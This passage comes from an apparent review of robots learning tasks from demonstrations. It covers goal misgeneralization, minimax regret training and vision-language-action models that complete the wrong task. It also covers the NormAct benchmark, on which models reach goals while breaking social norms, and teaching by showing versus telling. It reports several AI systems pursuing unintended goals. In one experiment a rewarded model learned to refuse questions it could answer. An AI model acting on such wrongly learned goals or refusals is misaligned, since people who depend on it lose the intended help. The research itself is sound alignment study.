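and he is about 98% sure that he should stop copying. If he had started out certain that all masters are careful, no number of mistakes would have changed his mind. Training only with experts may have given the agent something like that certainty.

Unlike the agent, which lost a point as soon as it entered a wrong sphere, the apprentice may not feel the effects of dust for years. He has less evidence that his master is wrong, but more ways to find out: he can ask someone else, read the official guidance, or remember what he learned at school. He also wants healthy lungs whatever his master does, so a warning about dust gives him a reason to change. Nothing in the experiment shows that the agent valued the right order independently of following.

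### Training against the worst case

In each of these experiments, the wrong goal did no harm in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that a wrong goal can also survive training when it does a little harm. The paper calls a situation distinguishing if some behaviour that is ideal for the wrong goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible score on the right one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing situations in training and $\beta$ their share in use, with total scores between 0 and 1. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score. The first theorem is that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training could settle on a policy that pursues the wrong goal in use and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best average score there.

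Suppose a robot scores 1 for keeping the plug in view and 0 for hiding it, and the hook is out of sight in one training workshop in a hundred. A robot that always uses the hook averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best score may produce that robot. In a town where nine workshops in ten have hidden hooks, the same robot averages 0.1. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how likely it is.

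Their remedy is to train on the situations where the robot does worst compared with what was possible. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score in a situation $\theta$ and the score the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Always using the hook has an average regret of only 0.01 in the training workshops, but its regret is 1 wherever the hook is hidden, so an opponent choosing the workshops would send the robot there until it learned better. The second theorem is that if a policy's worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, then

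$$V(\pi;\text{use}) \ \geq\ \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\text{use}) - \varepsilon$$

for any mixture of the allowed situations that it meets in use.

The proof starts with a policy that can observe which situation it is in. This policy could act ideally in each situation, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation, and therefore on average over any mixture of situations. If the policy can't observe everything relevant, the bound increases by the regret that no policy could avoid.

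Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on simulated mice in small grid mazes. In two of the three tasks, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. The regret-based methods stored mazes with high estimated regret and trained on those more often. When the cheese was usually in one corner, mice trained with any of these methods learned to go for the cheese with only 1% of the mazes distinguishing. The strongest version, which also made small edits to the stored mazes, still produced the right goal in all three tasks when one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

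That version had an advantage, because the researchers gave it the exact best possible score for every maze. A more realistic version used the best score the agent had achieved so far in each maze. In a task with keys and chests, the agent rarely got a high score by luck in mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated both the best possible score and the regret. In that task, the version that edited mazes did worse than ordinary training. The methods also could work only if training included distinguishing situations or the edits could create them.

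Lazzati and Metelli's cautious robot also minimized a worst case, but over all the goals that fit a demonstration. Minimax regret training requires an engineer who already knows the right goal and can score it reliably in unusual situations. A robot that has only a recording of the joiner can't calculate its regret in a workshop she never visited.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Most robots that can learn from one demonstration have trained on other tasks first, and that training may affect what they pursue later. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learned from rewards to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Some agents trained on one target and others on two in succession. The researchers then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, most of them new to it, and recorded which object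 it reached first.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring one. On pairs they hadn't used to set the scores, their predictions were right 89.73% of the time across 108 agents. Training hadn't required the agents to choose consistently between such objects.

Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the feature values until the target's value reaches a fixed amount. The table shows a simplified version in which every feature starts at zero, all features are equally easy to learn, and the target has to reach 4.

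| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

After learning to reach a red cross, the agent values a red ring at 2 because it is red. Training it to reach the red ring then only has to add 2 more, split between "red" and "ring". As a result, the agent prefers a blue cross to a blue ring, even though its most recent target was a ring. In the full model, each feature has its own learning rate, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model uses 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of those with two.

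Order had less effect overall than it might appear from the table, since a version of the model that ignored order did almost as well. It is also hard to predict which features will matter. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than colour, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young used only mazes, one type of network and one training method, and trained each agent only once.

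Later training can also select among behaviours that a system has already learned from examples. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on answers from two invented characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The model learned to imitate each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A questions. Accuracy on those rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model could still answer them, but the reward had trained it to imitate Alice, who refused B questions. Because the researchers built the model to fail this way, the result shows that such failures are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

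### What robots trained on demonstrations do

Some systems have shown signs of goal misgeneralization after learning from examples alone. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, where the correct response was to first ask the user for the unknown values. Given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, such as "What's 6?" *STEVE-1* (2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and can be given a task by video. Shown someone punching a cow, it may run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. This is a plausible misreading of a single demonstration, though *STEVE-1* doesn't report how often it happened.

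For robots, the most direct evidence comes from vision-language-action models. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took three models trained on demonstrations in a set of simulated scenes and gave them new instructions in the same scenes. All 50 new tasks were feasible. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction and how often it completed the task from its training instead.

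| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The models often finished a whole task, but it was the wrong one. Most training scenes had only one task each, so a model could tell what to do just by looking. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions completed 44.6% of 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

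It is less clear whether these robots pursue a goal or repeat a movement. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still closed on the empty space where the bottle usually stood, which looks like a memorized movement.

Fang and colleagues' results suggest a goal more than a fixed movement. When they removed the object from the old task, average success on new instructions in one group of scenes rose from 20% to 40%. A robot repeating a fixed movement would have gone to the empty spot anyway, so the robot seems to have been reaching for the object itself. But removing an object also simplifies the scene, which could account for some of the improvement.

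π0.5 was also tested on a physical arm, with the objects moved between trials. In each scene, the robot had seen 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one of each alternative. With three identical white cups in a row, it had learned mainly to take the middle one. When told to take the left cup, it touched the correct one in only 20% of trials, and when told to take the right cup, in only 30%.

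The robot succeeded in only 3 of 40 trials on four neglected tasks when it had no demonstrations of them. One demonstration of each task raised this to 8 of 40, and two raised it to 22 of 40, though the robot still had 20 demonstrations of the main task. Like the few randomly placed coins in CoinRun, the extra demonstrations distinguished two goals that had previously coincided.

Fang and colleagues can also strengthen the instruction without collecting more demonstrations. They calculate the robot's action with the instruction, $u_{\text{with}}$, and without it, $u_{\text{without}}$, and exaggerate the difference:

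$$u = u_{\text{without}} + 1.5\,(u_{\text{with}} - u_{\text{without}}).$$

If the arm would move 6 cm towards the old object without an instruction and 2 cm with one, the formula cancels the movement. With a second network supplying the action without an instruction, the formula raised π0.5's success on the new simulated tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced completion of the old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%. The instruction must therefore have already influenced the robot's actions, though often too little to change which task it did.

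According to *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), replacing π0.5's internal representation of one instruction with that of another also redirects the arm to the other task's object. The swap switches the whole behaviour at once, as a change of goal would, but it doesn't show that the model looks for the object rather than reaching for a remembered place.

There is therefore good evidence that robots trained on demonstrations can competently carry out the wrong task, but much less evidence that they do so by pursuing a goal. A clearer test would be to move the old object somewhere new, block the usual path to it, and then ask the robot for a different object. If the robot got around the obstacle to reach the old object, it would be hard to describe it as repeating a movement.

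## How much do current robots get right when shown a task once or told only its goal?

Many of the robots in the previous section failed by repeating tasks they had practised. A robot shown a new task once has to do what the teacher did rather than what it practised, without simply replaying the recorded movements. Several teams reported progress on this in 2026, using methods that differ mainly in what the robot takes from the demonstration.

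### Following a video stage by stage

*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that watches one video of a person doing a job, then does it. The robot estimates which stage of the video it has reached, predicts what its own cameras would show as the next stage unfolds, and works out the movements that would produce those images. It repeats these steps after every 32 small movements. Because the predicted images show a gripper where the video shows a hand, they let the robot translate the person's movements into its own.

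Earlier systems also received a video, but engineers trained them to predict a fixed stretch of the robot's own recording, such as the next second. People and robots work at different speeds, so that second may not match any particular part of the video. The network then learns to make little use of the video, much as shortcut learning leads other models to ignore their instructions.

Chen and colleagues instead match the two recordings by stage. Let $f(t)$ be the video frame that shows the same stage as moment $t$ in the robot's recording, and let $g(j)$ be the robot's moment that matches video frame $j$. The network learns to predict the robot's recording at the moments

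$$g(f(t)),\ g(f(t)+1),\ \ldots,\ g(f(t)+31).$$

Suppose the robot works at a quarter of the person's speed, and moment 400 of the robot's recording matches frame 100 of the video. Frames 100 to 131 then match moments 400 to 524. If the person had worked more slowly, the same number of frames would cover a shorter stretch of the robot's recording. The network therefore has to use the video to determine how far ahead to predict.

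Chen and colleagues tested how much each part of this idea contributes:

| What the network received and predicted | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| The whole video, with a fixed stretch to predict | 21% |
| The part of the video at the same clock time | 29% |
| The part of the video at the same stage | 45% |
| The same stage, with the prediction tied to the video | 62% |

They tested each system 20 times on each of ten tasks. The best rival that also watched one video averaged about 19% success, and the best that received only a written instruction averaged about 17%. The strongest rival, a model retrained for each task on 50 demonstrations that an operator gave by steering the robot remotely, averaged 56%. With 200 trials per system, a six-point lead would be only about 1.2 standard errors, so HOST may be no better than this rival. But HOST was ready to start after an average of 29 seconds,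 while collecting the demonstrations and retraining took at least four hours. Retraining also damaged old skills, and even the least affected rival kept only 43% of its earlier success on seven familiar tasks.

The 29 seconds don't include HOST's earlier training. Chen and colleagues started with a network that could already generate video, then trained it on 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks. They added 5,847 videos of people, each paired with robot recordings of the same task. Without the robot recordings, the system did poorly on new tasks.

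If HOST could manage the joiner's job, it would probably copy the unplugging, along with the hook and the broom, because its training rewards following the video. It might cope badly if a colleague pushed the plug back in, because it uses only part of the video at a time and that part never moves backwards. Once the robot has moved on to the nut, it can't return to the frames that show the saw being unplugged. Its training also includes nothing that marks one stage as a condition for the others.

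A video also can't show how hard the joiner tightens the nut, and Chen and colleagues list missing force information as a limitation. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Li and Brock, 2026) approaches this problem through touch. A person guides the robot's arm through a task once, and the software records what guided each movement, such as a surface, a hinge or a sliding rail, rather than the exact path. For a door, the robot learns to turn the handle until the door can be pulled, whatever angle that takes.

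One demonstration often leaves it unclear what was guiding the movement. In one system, the robot therefore repeats the demonstration with small exploratory movements, and a person corrects it when it fails. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven tasks, which included locks, latches and drawers. This impressive result depends on the exploration and corrections as well as the demonstration. Exploration works well for learning which way a latch turns, but it would be dangerous for finding out whether a saw is live.

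### Scoring the possible reasons

Rational Inverse Reasoning, the system whose formal language for goals and constraints appeared at the start, tries to infer why the demonstrator acted as she did. Zandonati and colleagues convert the recording into a three-dimensional model of the scene. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, proposes short programs that could describe the demonstrator's intent. A planner then calculates how a sensible person with each intent might have done the job, and the system scores each program by how likely it makes the demonstration. The vision-language model uses the scores to revise its proposals. In a new scene, the robot runs the best program and plans its own movements, so it doesn't have to copy the demonstrator's.

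A program scores higher if it explains a detour or includes a requirement that the demonstrator would seldom have met by accident. Zandonati and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster. If only 2% of the easy ways to get the mug there would keep it upright, then seeing it stay upright is $1/0.02 = 50$ times as likely when the task requires it as when it doesn't.

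The score has the same problem with safety rules as Scobee and Sastry's method does. The numbers below for the joiner are invented, and the last row covers only plans that begin by unplugging the saw.

| Possible requirement | Easy plans that meet it anyway | Support from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep the bench | 1% | 100 times |
| Unplug the saw first | 5% | 20 times |
| Hang the plug on the hook | 5% | 20 times |
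| Keep the saw unplugged until the nut is tight | 99% | 1.01 times |

The system would correctly infer that the joiner meant to unplug the saw. It would be equally confident that she meant to do what she did with the hook, and more confident that she meant to sweep. But hardly any sensible plan plugs the saw back in halfway through, so her demonstration is almost no evidence for a rule that it must stay unplugged. The vision-language model might still generate that rule, since its training text probably includes warnings about power tools. The optional preference for shorter programs, if used, would count against the rule.

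Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on 35 simulated puzzles with coloured shapes on a flat surface. In one, the robot had to put the largest triangle at the top right, then the other triangles at the bottom left. On the 25 puzzles about position and order, the system's plans succeeded in new layouts 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. Without the planner's scores, the success rates were 19% and 22%, so the scores helped more with three demonstrations than with one.

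They also showed people videos of the puzzle demonstrations and asked them to describe the task. People made plenty of mistakes but identified the intent more often than the system did. After three demonstrations, the system did better than people who had seen one. It also matched people when it could offer five explanations and needed only one to be right, but that comparison favours the system, because people had only one guess. The puzzles involve no tools, dangers or other people, so they leave out much of the experience that an apprentice would bring to using a saw.

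The tests on a real robot arm used four long sorting and tidying jobs, each with three sets of demonstrations. The system identified the right intent for three of the four jobs, whether it had seen one demonstration or three. Its plans succeeded in new scenes 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Those rates were 34 and 28 percentage points higher than those of planning baselines that used a vision-language model without the scores. The baselines never identified the intent, and Zandonati and colleagues attribute the baselines' few successes to coincidence.

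Those percentages come from plans tested in computer reconstructions of real scenes. When the arm carried out the plans, it also missed or dropped objects. The system needed no training on recordings of similar tasks, but its engineers had to supply a planner with ready-made skills. Those skills cover picking up, moving and putting down objects, so the system could understand much of the joiner's job and still be unable to undo the nut.

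### Giving the video to a general model

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026, *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*) connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to a robot without further training. Their software selects a few still frames from a demonstration video (eight for picking up a towel, six for a notebook) and sends them to the model with the instruction and the current camera images. The model replies with a position for the gripper. The software then calculates the joint angles, moves the arm and sends back new images, and the model chooses the next movement.

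The video showed a person for the towel and notebook tasks and a remote-controlled robot for the other two tasks in the table. In some trials of those two tasks, the model also received a record of the robot's movements.

| Task | No demonstration | Video | Video and recorded movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a red towel | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | not tested |
| Pick up a notebook | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | not tested |
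| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pull out a plug and put it back | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The last result is uncertain, because the paper's text gives it as 0 of 3.

If the video of a person made no difference, there would be a one-in-five chance that both successes with the towel fell in the video trials. The same is true of the notebook, so the chance of both results together would be one in 25. The video probably helped, but three trials are too few to show how reliable the robot is. The robot was also slow. The towel trials took an average of 18.9 minutes and about 77 decisions with the video, compared with 24.6 minutes and 96 decisions without it.

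Two other general models each tried the task once with the same towel video. Fable 5.1 got only 30% of the way through and Kimi K3 only 20%, but single runs aren't enough to rank the models.

The plug task resembles the joiner's first step. GPT-6 Astra may well have inferred from the video that the plug had to come out and go back in, but it failed all three times. Cheng and colleagues conclude more generally that a demonstration can improve a model's choice of actions without giving it precise control over contact. A robot could therefore learn the right safety rule but be unable to follow it.

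### What counted as success

Cheng and colleagues' software prompts the model to preserve the order of the stages and to explain any necessary departure from the demonstration. But they judged success only by the final scene, so a trial in which the robot's two arms collided could still count as a success unless the collision triggered a safety stop. The arms collided repeatedly, and the robot's motion planner doesn't check for collisions.

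Judging only the final scene would miss the most important part of the joiner's job, which is that she unplugged the saw before changing the blade. A robot could change the blade while the saw was still plugged in, then pull out the plug, hang it on the hook and sweep the bench, and the final scene would be exactly the same.

Huang and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that puts an object in the right place but grasps it by the wrong part. If the lesson included a particular order or contact, the robot has to get those right too in order to succeed. Zandonati and colleagues come closest to this standard, because they required a plan to satisfy the demonstrator's whole intent, including any order and constraints. However, their tasks involved sorting and tidying, not danger or other people.

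For HOST, human evaluators judged each trial against criteria for completing the task. Chen and colleagues describe their 50 tasks in terms of objects, tools and kinds of movement, and report no separate score for safety or courtesy. When they changed the robot's surroundings, its success rate fell by one percentage point under different lighting, four with unfamiliar objects, six in a different scene and nine when a person moved an object during the task. These losses are small, but they only measure whether the robot can still finish the job, so a robot that found a hook behind a cabinet and hid the plug there might count as coping well.

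One of Cheng and colleagues' tests did include a social rule, taking turns. GPT-6 Astra played noughts and crosses against a person and won or drew all three games. It had presumably learned the game's rules long before it was connected to a robot.

Huang and colleagues suggest checking whether a robot's behaviour changes appropriately when only the teaching changes. For the joiner's job, an engineer could record two videos with the same blade, saw and bench, hanging the plug on the hook in one and laying it on the saw table in the other. A robot that follows whichever video it was shown is using the demonstrated procedure. To find out whether it has also learned the reason, the engineer could then move the hook behind a cabinet. None of the reports on these experiments describes such a test for a safety rule.

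### Reaching the goal and breaking the norm

A robot that knows only its goal has to get the rules from its surroundings and its earlier training. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general models do this in 550 simulated scenes. Each scene gives the model an ordinary goal that it can reach with or without breaking a norm. For example, the model has to reach a bin across a road, with a crosswalk in view, but the instruction mentions only the bin.

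The scenes cover eleven kinds of task, with 50 scenes of each. The model receives a first-person image and a second image that labels the objects, then chooses from a list of actions such as waiting, speaking to someone or turning off a tap. It doesn't have to control any joints, so poor motor control can't cause it to break a norm. Zhao and colleagues score the model's actions, not its explanations. If it breaks the norm on the way to the goal, it fails the norm test even if the final scene looks right.

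GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro were tested in 1,650 trials for each type of instruction. With no hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and respected the norm in 24.7%. In 779 of these trials, nearly half, they reached the goal but broke the norm.

Zhao and colleagues then added either a general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, or the rule itself, such as to use the crosswalk.

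| Instruction | Respected the norm | Respected the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Goal and a general reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Goal and the rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

The general reminder helped a great deal even though it didn't specify what to do, so the models must often have already learned the norm but failed to apply it. But even when given the norm explicitly, they broke it in more than a third of trials.

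The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are the percentages of trials in which the models respected the norm:

| Task | Goal only | General reminder | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a shared object back after using it | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Wash a used dish | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Stay out of a private room | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Wait in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
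| Cross the road at the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Avoid interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Leave other people's belongings alone | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |

The first two tasks are like the joiner's sweeping, a courtesy to the next person after the real work is finished. Without a hint, the models never did either one in 150 trials. The test's design may be part of the reason. A trial ends as soon as the model decides the task is complete, so a person who ate some bread and left the plate for later would also fail.

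Some of the other norms are debatable. In the private-room task, a friend asks the model to help find his ball, which is in a bedroom with the door open. Many people would take the request as permission to go in. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their norms aren't universal, and they give no score for people, so it is hard to tell how far 24.7% falls short of ordinary behaviour.

Stating a rule sometimes led the models to give up on the goal. In the interruption task, the model has to ask someone for directions without interrupting a conversation. When the instruction included the rule, the models followed it more often, but the share of trials in which they both followed it and asked someone fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of all trials, they followed the rule by asking nobody.

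Of the eleven tasks, crossing the road comes closest to involving a physical hazard, and the rule made almost no difference there. The test checks the model's path, so a model that failed might have tried to use the crosswalk but strayed into the road. Zhao and colleagues also cite IS-Bench, a separate benchmark of how well such models handle physical risks in household tasks. NormAct's own results are mainly about courtesy, and a model that fails at courtesy, such as by not returning a mop, may still notice a danger such as a running saw.

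All three developers have released newer models, including the GPT-6 Astra that picked up the towel, so current models may score higher.

### Why describing the scene helped

If the models know the norms but don't apply them, more information about norms may not help. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro by adding different kinds of text to the goal:

| Added text | Reached the goal | Respected the norm | Both |
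|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| General reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint written by a small model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The database has more than 150,000 entries about how people behave in different settings. Software retrieved the five that best matched the instruction, the visible objects and the location, but they barely helped. A few sentences about the scene, such as one saying that people were standing in line near the pickup point, worked almost as well as the rule itself.

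Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is noticing which parts of a scene matter. The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the team didn't check whether the five entries were relevant. The search may have found the wrong norms. The rule is also information about norms, and it helped more than anything else, so the model seems to need the one norm that applies.

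The descriptions also contained more than the bare facts, because the person who wrote them had already picked out the details that mattered. The one for the private-room task even includes an instruction for the model to consider whether it should enter although the door is open, which is very nearly the rule. Similarly, an apprentice in the workshop would hardly need to hear the rule if someone told him that the saw was plugged in and his hand was going near the blade.

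A robot might be able to produce such hints for itself. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to write a hint about what mattered, given the first-person image and the goal. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and its hints more than doubled how often Gemini 3 Pro respected the norm. When the researchers withheld the image from the small model, the share of trials in which the goal was reached and the norm respected fell from 46.0% to 15.8%. The hints therefore depended on the scene as well as the goal.

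With no hint, a classifier attributed the three models' failures to a missed norm in 47.3% of all trials. When the instruction included the rule, that fell to 12.5%, but failures from sacrificing the goal to the norm, or the norm to the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. Some of these models could recognize a rule but couldn't find a plan that followed it and still got the job done.

NormAct includes no demonstrations, so it measures what a model does without being shown the task. One demonstration would probably help most with norms that require a visible action. A robot that watched someone mop a floor and put the mop back would at least have seen the step that the models always left out. It would learn much less from watching someone search a house without entering the bedroom. The robot would need to ask about a norm like that, or the teacher would need to state it.

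## What can a teacher add to the demonstration?

A joiner who knows that a learner is watching can change how she does the job. She might pull out the plug slowly, hold it up, and look from the plug to the blade before she touches the nut. None of this helps to change the blade, so the learner has reason to take it as a hint. She can also point things out, answer questions and explain her reasons, each of which takes time and removes a different part of the ambiguity.

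### Showing instead of just doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of someone cooking a chicken in front of a complete beginner. She makes sure he sees her wash her hands after touching the raw meat, which suggests to him that the meat mustn't touch other food. In their model, a teacher predicts what a watcher would conclude from each possible performance, and favours those that lead to the right conclusion. Let $P_{\text{watch}}(R \mid \tau)$ be how strongly a watcher would believe in the reward $R$ after seeing the performance $\tau$, if he thought she was just working. The teacher then chooses her performance with probability

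$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{watch}}(R \mid \tau)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\tau'} P_{\text{watch}}(R \mid \tau')^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how strongly she favours clear performances.

Suppose the joiner only needs the plug to stay in sight. When she is working, she hangs it on the hook beside the saw 70% of the time and lays it on the saw table the other 30%. A joiner who thought plugs had to hang up would always use the hook. If the watcher starts out finding both rules equally plausible, he will be $0.7/(0.7+1) = 41\%$ sure that the rule is "in sight" after seeing her use the hook, and certain of it after seeing her use the table. With $\alpha = 1$, a joiner who is teaching chooses each place in proportion to how sure it would make him of the right rule, so she would use the table $1/(1+0.41) = 71\%$ of the time instead of 30%.

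Ho and colleagues tested the model with simple online games. In one, 58 people moved across a grid to a goal. White squares were safe, but each of three other colours was either safe or took away 2 points. All the players knew which colours were safe. Half only had to reach the goal, while the other half also had to show the safe colours to a partner who would later face a new grid. Players with a partner made detours over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between two of them. They returned to a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others, but both groups scored about the same.

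In another game, the partner had to learn which of three squares was the goal. Players who were showing the partner the goal were more likely to approach it from the side that made it obvious which square they were heading for. Some also swerved on the way to the corner goal, although the model hadn't predicted this.

A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the values of the colours better from players who were showing the task than from players who were just doing it. The algorithm assumes that a demonstrator is just doing the task, so a robot can benefit from a lesson without recognising it as one.

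Ho, Cushman and colleagues later had other people watch recordings from the colour game and judge which colours were safe (*Communication in Action*, 2020). Watching someone who had been giving a demonstration raised the odds of a correct answer by about 50%. Telling watchers that their partner was trying to show them something raised the odds by only 14%, though it increased their confidence about as much as a better demonstration did.

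Ho and colleagues also designed a game in which green squares sometimes carried the player over the next square. They worked either three times in four or one time in four, and players lost 10 points if they landed on a red square. Players who had to show a partner how well the green squares worked took more jumps that might land them on red. A player who risks such a jump must expect it to succeed, so a watcher can learn from the attempt even if it fails. Watching these players more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling watchers that the player was teaching made no difference.

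The joiner can't take a comparable risk with a live saw, but she could press the switch after pulling out the plug. When nothing happens, the learner sees that the joiner unplugged the saw to cut power to the blade. This takes a second and helps the learner tell the safety step from the joiner's habits better than slow movements would.

The teacher also has to guess what the learner might misunderstand. If it never occurs to her that the learner could think the plug has to be hung up, she has no reason to lay the plug on the table.

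### When the learner expects a lesson

A learner who knows that the joiner is choosing her actions to teach him can infer more from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same score, but only the person knows what earns points. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as if she were acting alone. In the cooperative version, she may do better by working less efficiently for a while, if that helps the robot score more later.

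Suppose the robot next works at the bench where the only hook is behind a cabinet. It can use that hook, lay the plug on the saw table, or stop and ask. Following the joiner's rule scores 1 point and breaking it scores −2. Asking scores 0, because it gets the right answer but interrupts her. The robot should therefore act without asking only if it is more than two-thirds sure of the rule.

If the robot assumes that the joiner is just working and sees her use the hook, it is 59% sure that plugs must hang up, so it asks. But a joiner who is teaching "in sight" would always use the saw table, as the hook would be ambiguous. A robot that expects a lesson can therefore take the hook to mean "hang it up" and get on with the job. If the two rules are equally likely, the average scores are:

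| | Robot assumes she is just working | Robot assumes she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| She is just working | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| She is teaching | 0.50 | 1.00 |

She and the robot do best when she is teaching and the robot assumes she is. They do worst when the robot assumes she is teaching but she is just working, because it then hides the plug whenever she uses the hook for convenience.

Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that these four cases come in the same order in any game with a shared score. If $V$ is the average score, with the person's behaviour first and the robot's assumption second, then

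$$V(\text{teach},\text{teach}) \geq V(\text{teach},\text{work}) \geq V(\text{work},\text{work}) \geq V(\text{work},\text{teach}).$$

The proof relies on how each player adapts to the other. A robot that assumes the person is just working makes the best use of watching someone work, which gives the last inequality. The teacher shows that robot whatever it will learn most from, so the pair score at least as much as they would if she just worked. A robot that expects a lesson makes the best use of watching that teacher, which gives the first inequality.

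So the pair never score more when the robot wrongly expects a lesson than when it wrongly assumes ordinary work. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data supported this result. But the ranking doesn't show which mistake lowers the score more, compared with the right assumption. In the table, wrongly expecting a lesson lowers the average from 0.15 to −0.05, while missing a real lesson lowers it from 1.00 to 0.50. With these numbers, the robot should assume a lesson if it thinks the chance of one is above 29%. The joiner could also tell the robot whether she is teaching. That takes her no effort, but if she then teaches carelessly, a learner who trusts her will become too confident about the hook.

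### Telling the learner what matters

A teacher can use words to distinguish between interpretations that a single demonstration leaves open, but words depend on what the teacher and learner can both see. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared teaching through language with teaching by demonstration in a cooperative game. Differences in what the teacher and learner perceived hurt language more than demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. If the joiner says "watch the plug" and the robot's camera shows three plugs, her demonstration can establish which one she means.

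Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, combine the two for a robot arm that hands someone a mug across a table with a laptop on it. The arm's situation consists of 19 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person. With each demonstration, the teacher gives an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model then marks each number as relevant to the instruction ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). During training, the software alters the numbers one at a time and adds a penalty,

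$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\big|R(x^{(j)}) - R(x)\big|,$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is the situation $x$ with number $j$ altered. A relevant number adds nothing to the penalty, so the learned reward can depend on it freely.

If the joiner says "Keep the plug where you can see it", the plug's height should be irrelevant. Suppose the robot's first guess at the reward rises by 2 points when the plug moves up to the height of the hook. The penalty for that change is 2, so training makes the reward depend less on height.

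Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked well with perfect marks but poorly with the language model's marks, because the model makes mistakes and a robot can't learn from a number it never receives. The penalty tolerated the errors better. In simulation, a rival method that used the same instructions without any marks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. On a physical arm, average regret was 44.8% lower with the penalty than with the rival method, and 59.4% lower when the marks were perfect.

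People often give vague instructions, such as "Stay away" without saying from what. Hwang and colleagues gave a second language model the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points. If the teacher's path detours around a laptop, the model can fill in "from the laptop". In tests with six simple preferences, the model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

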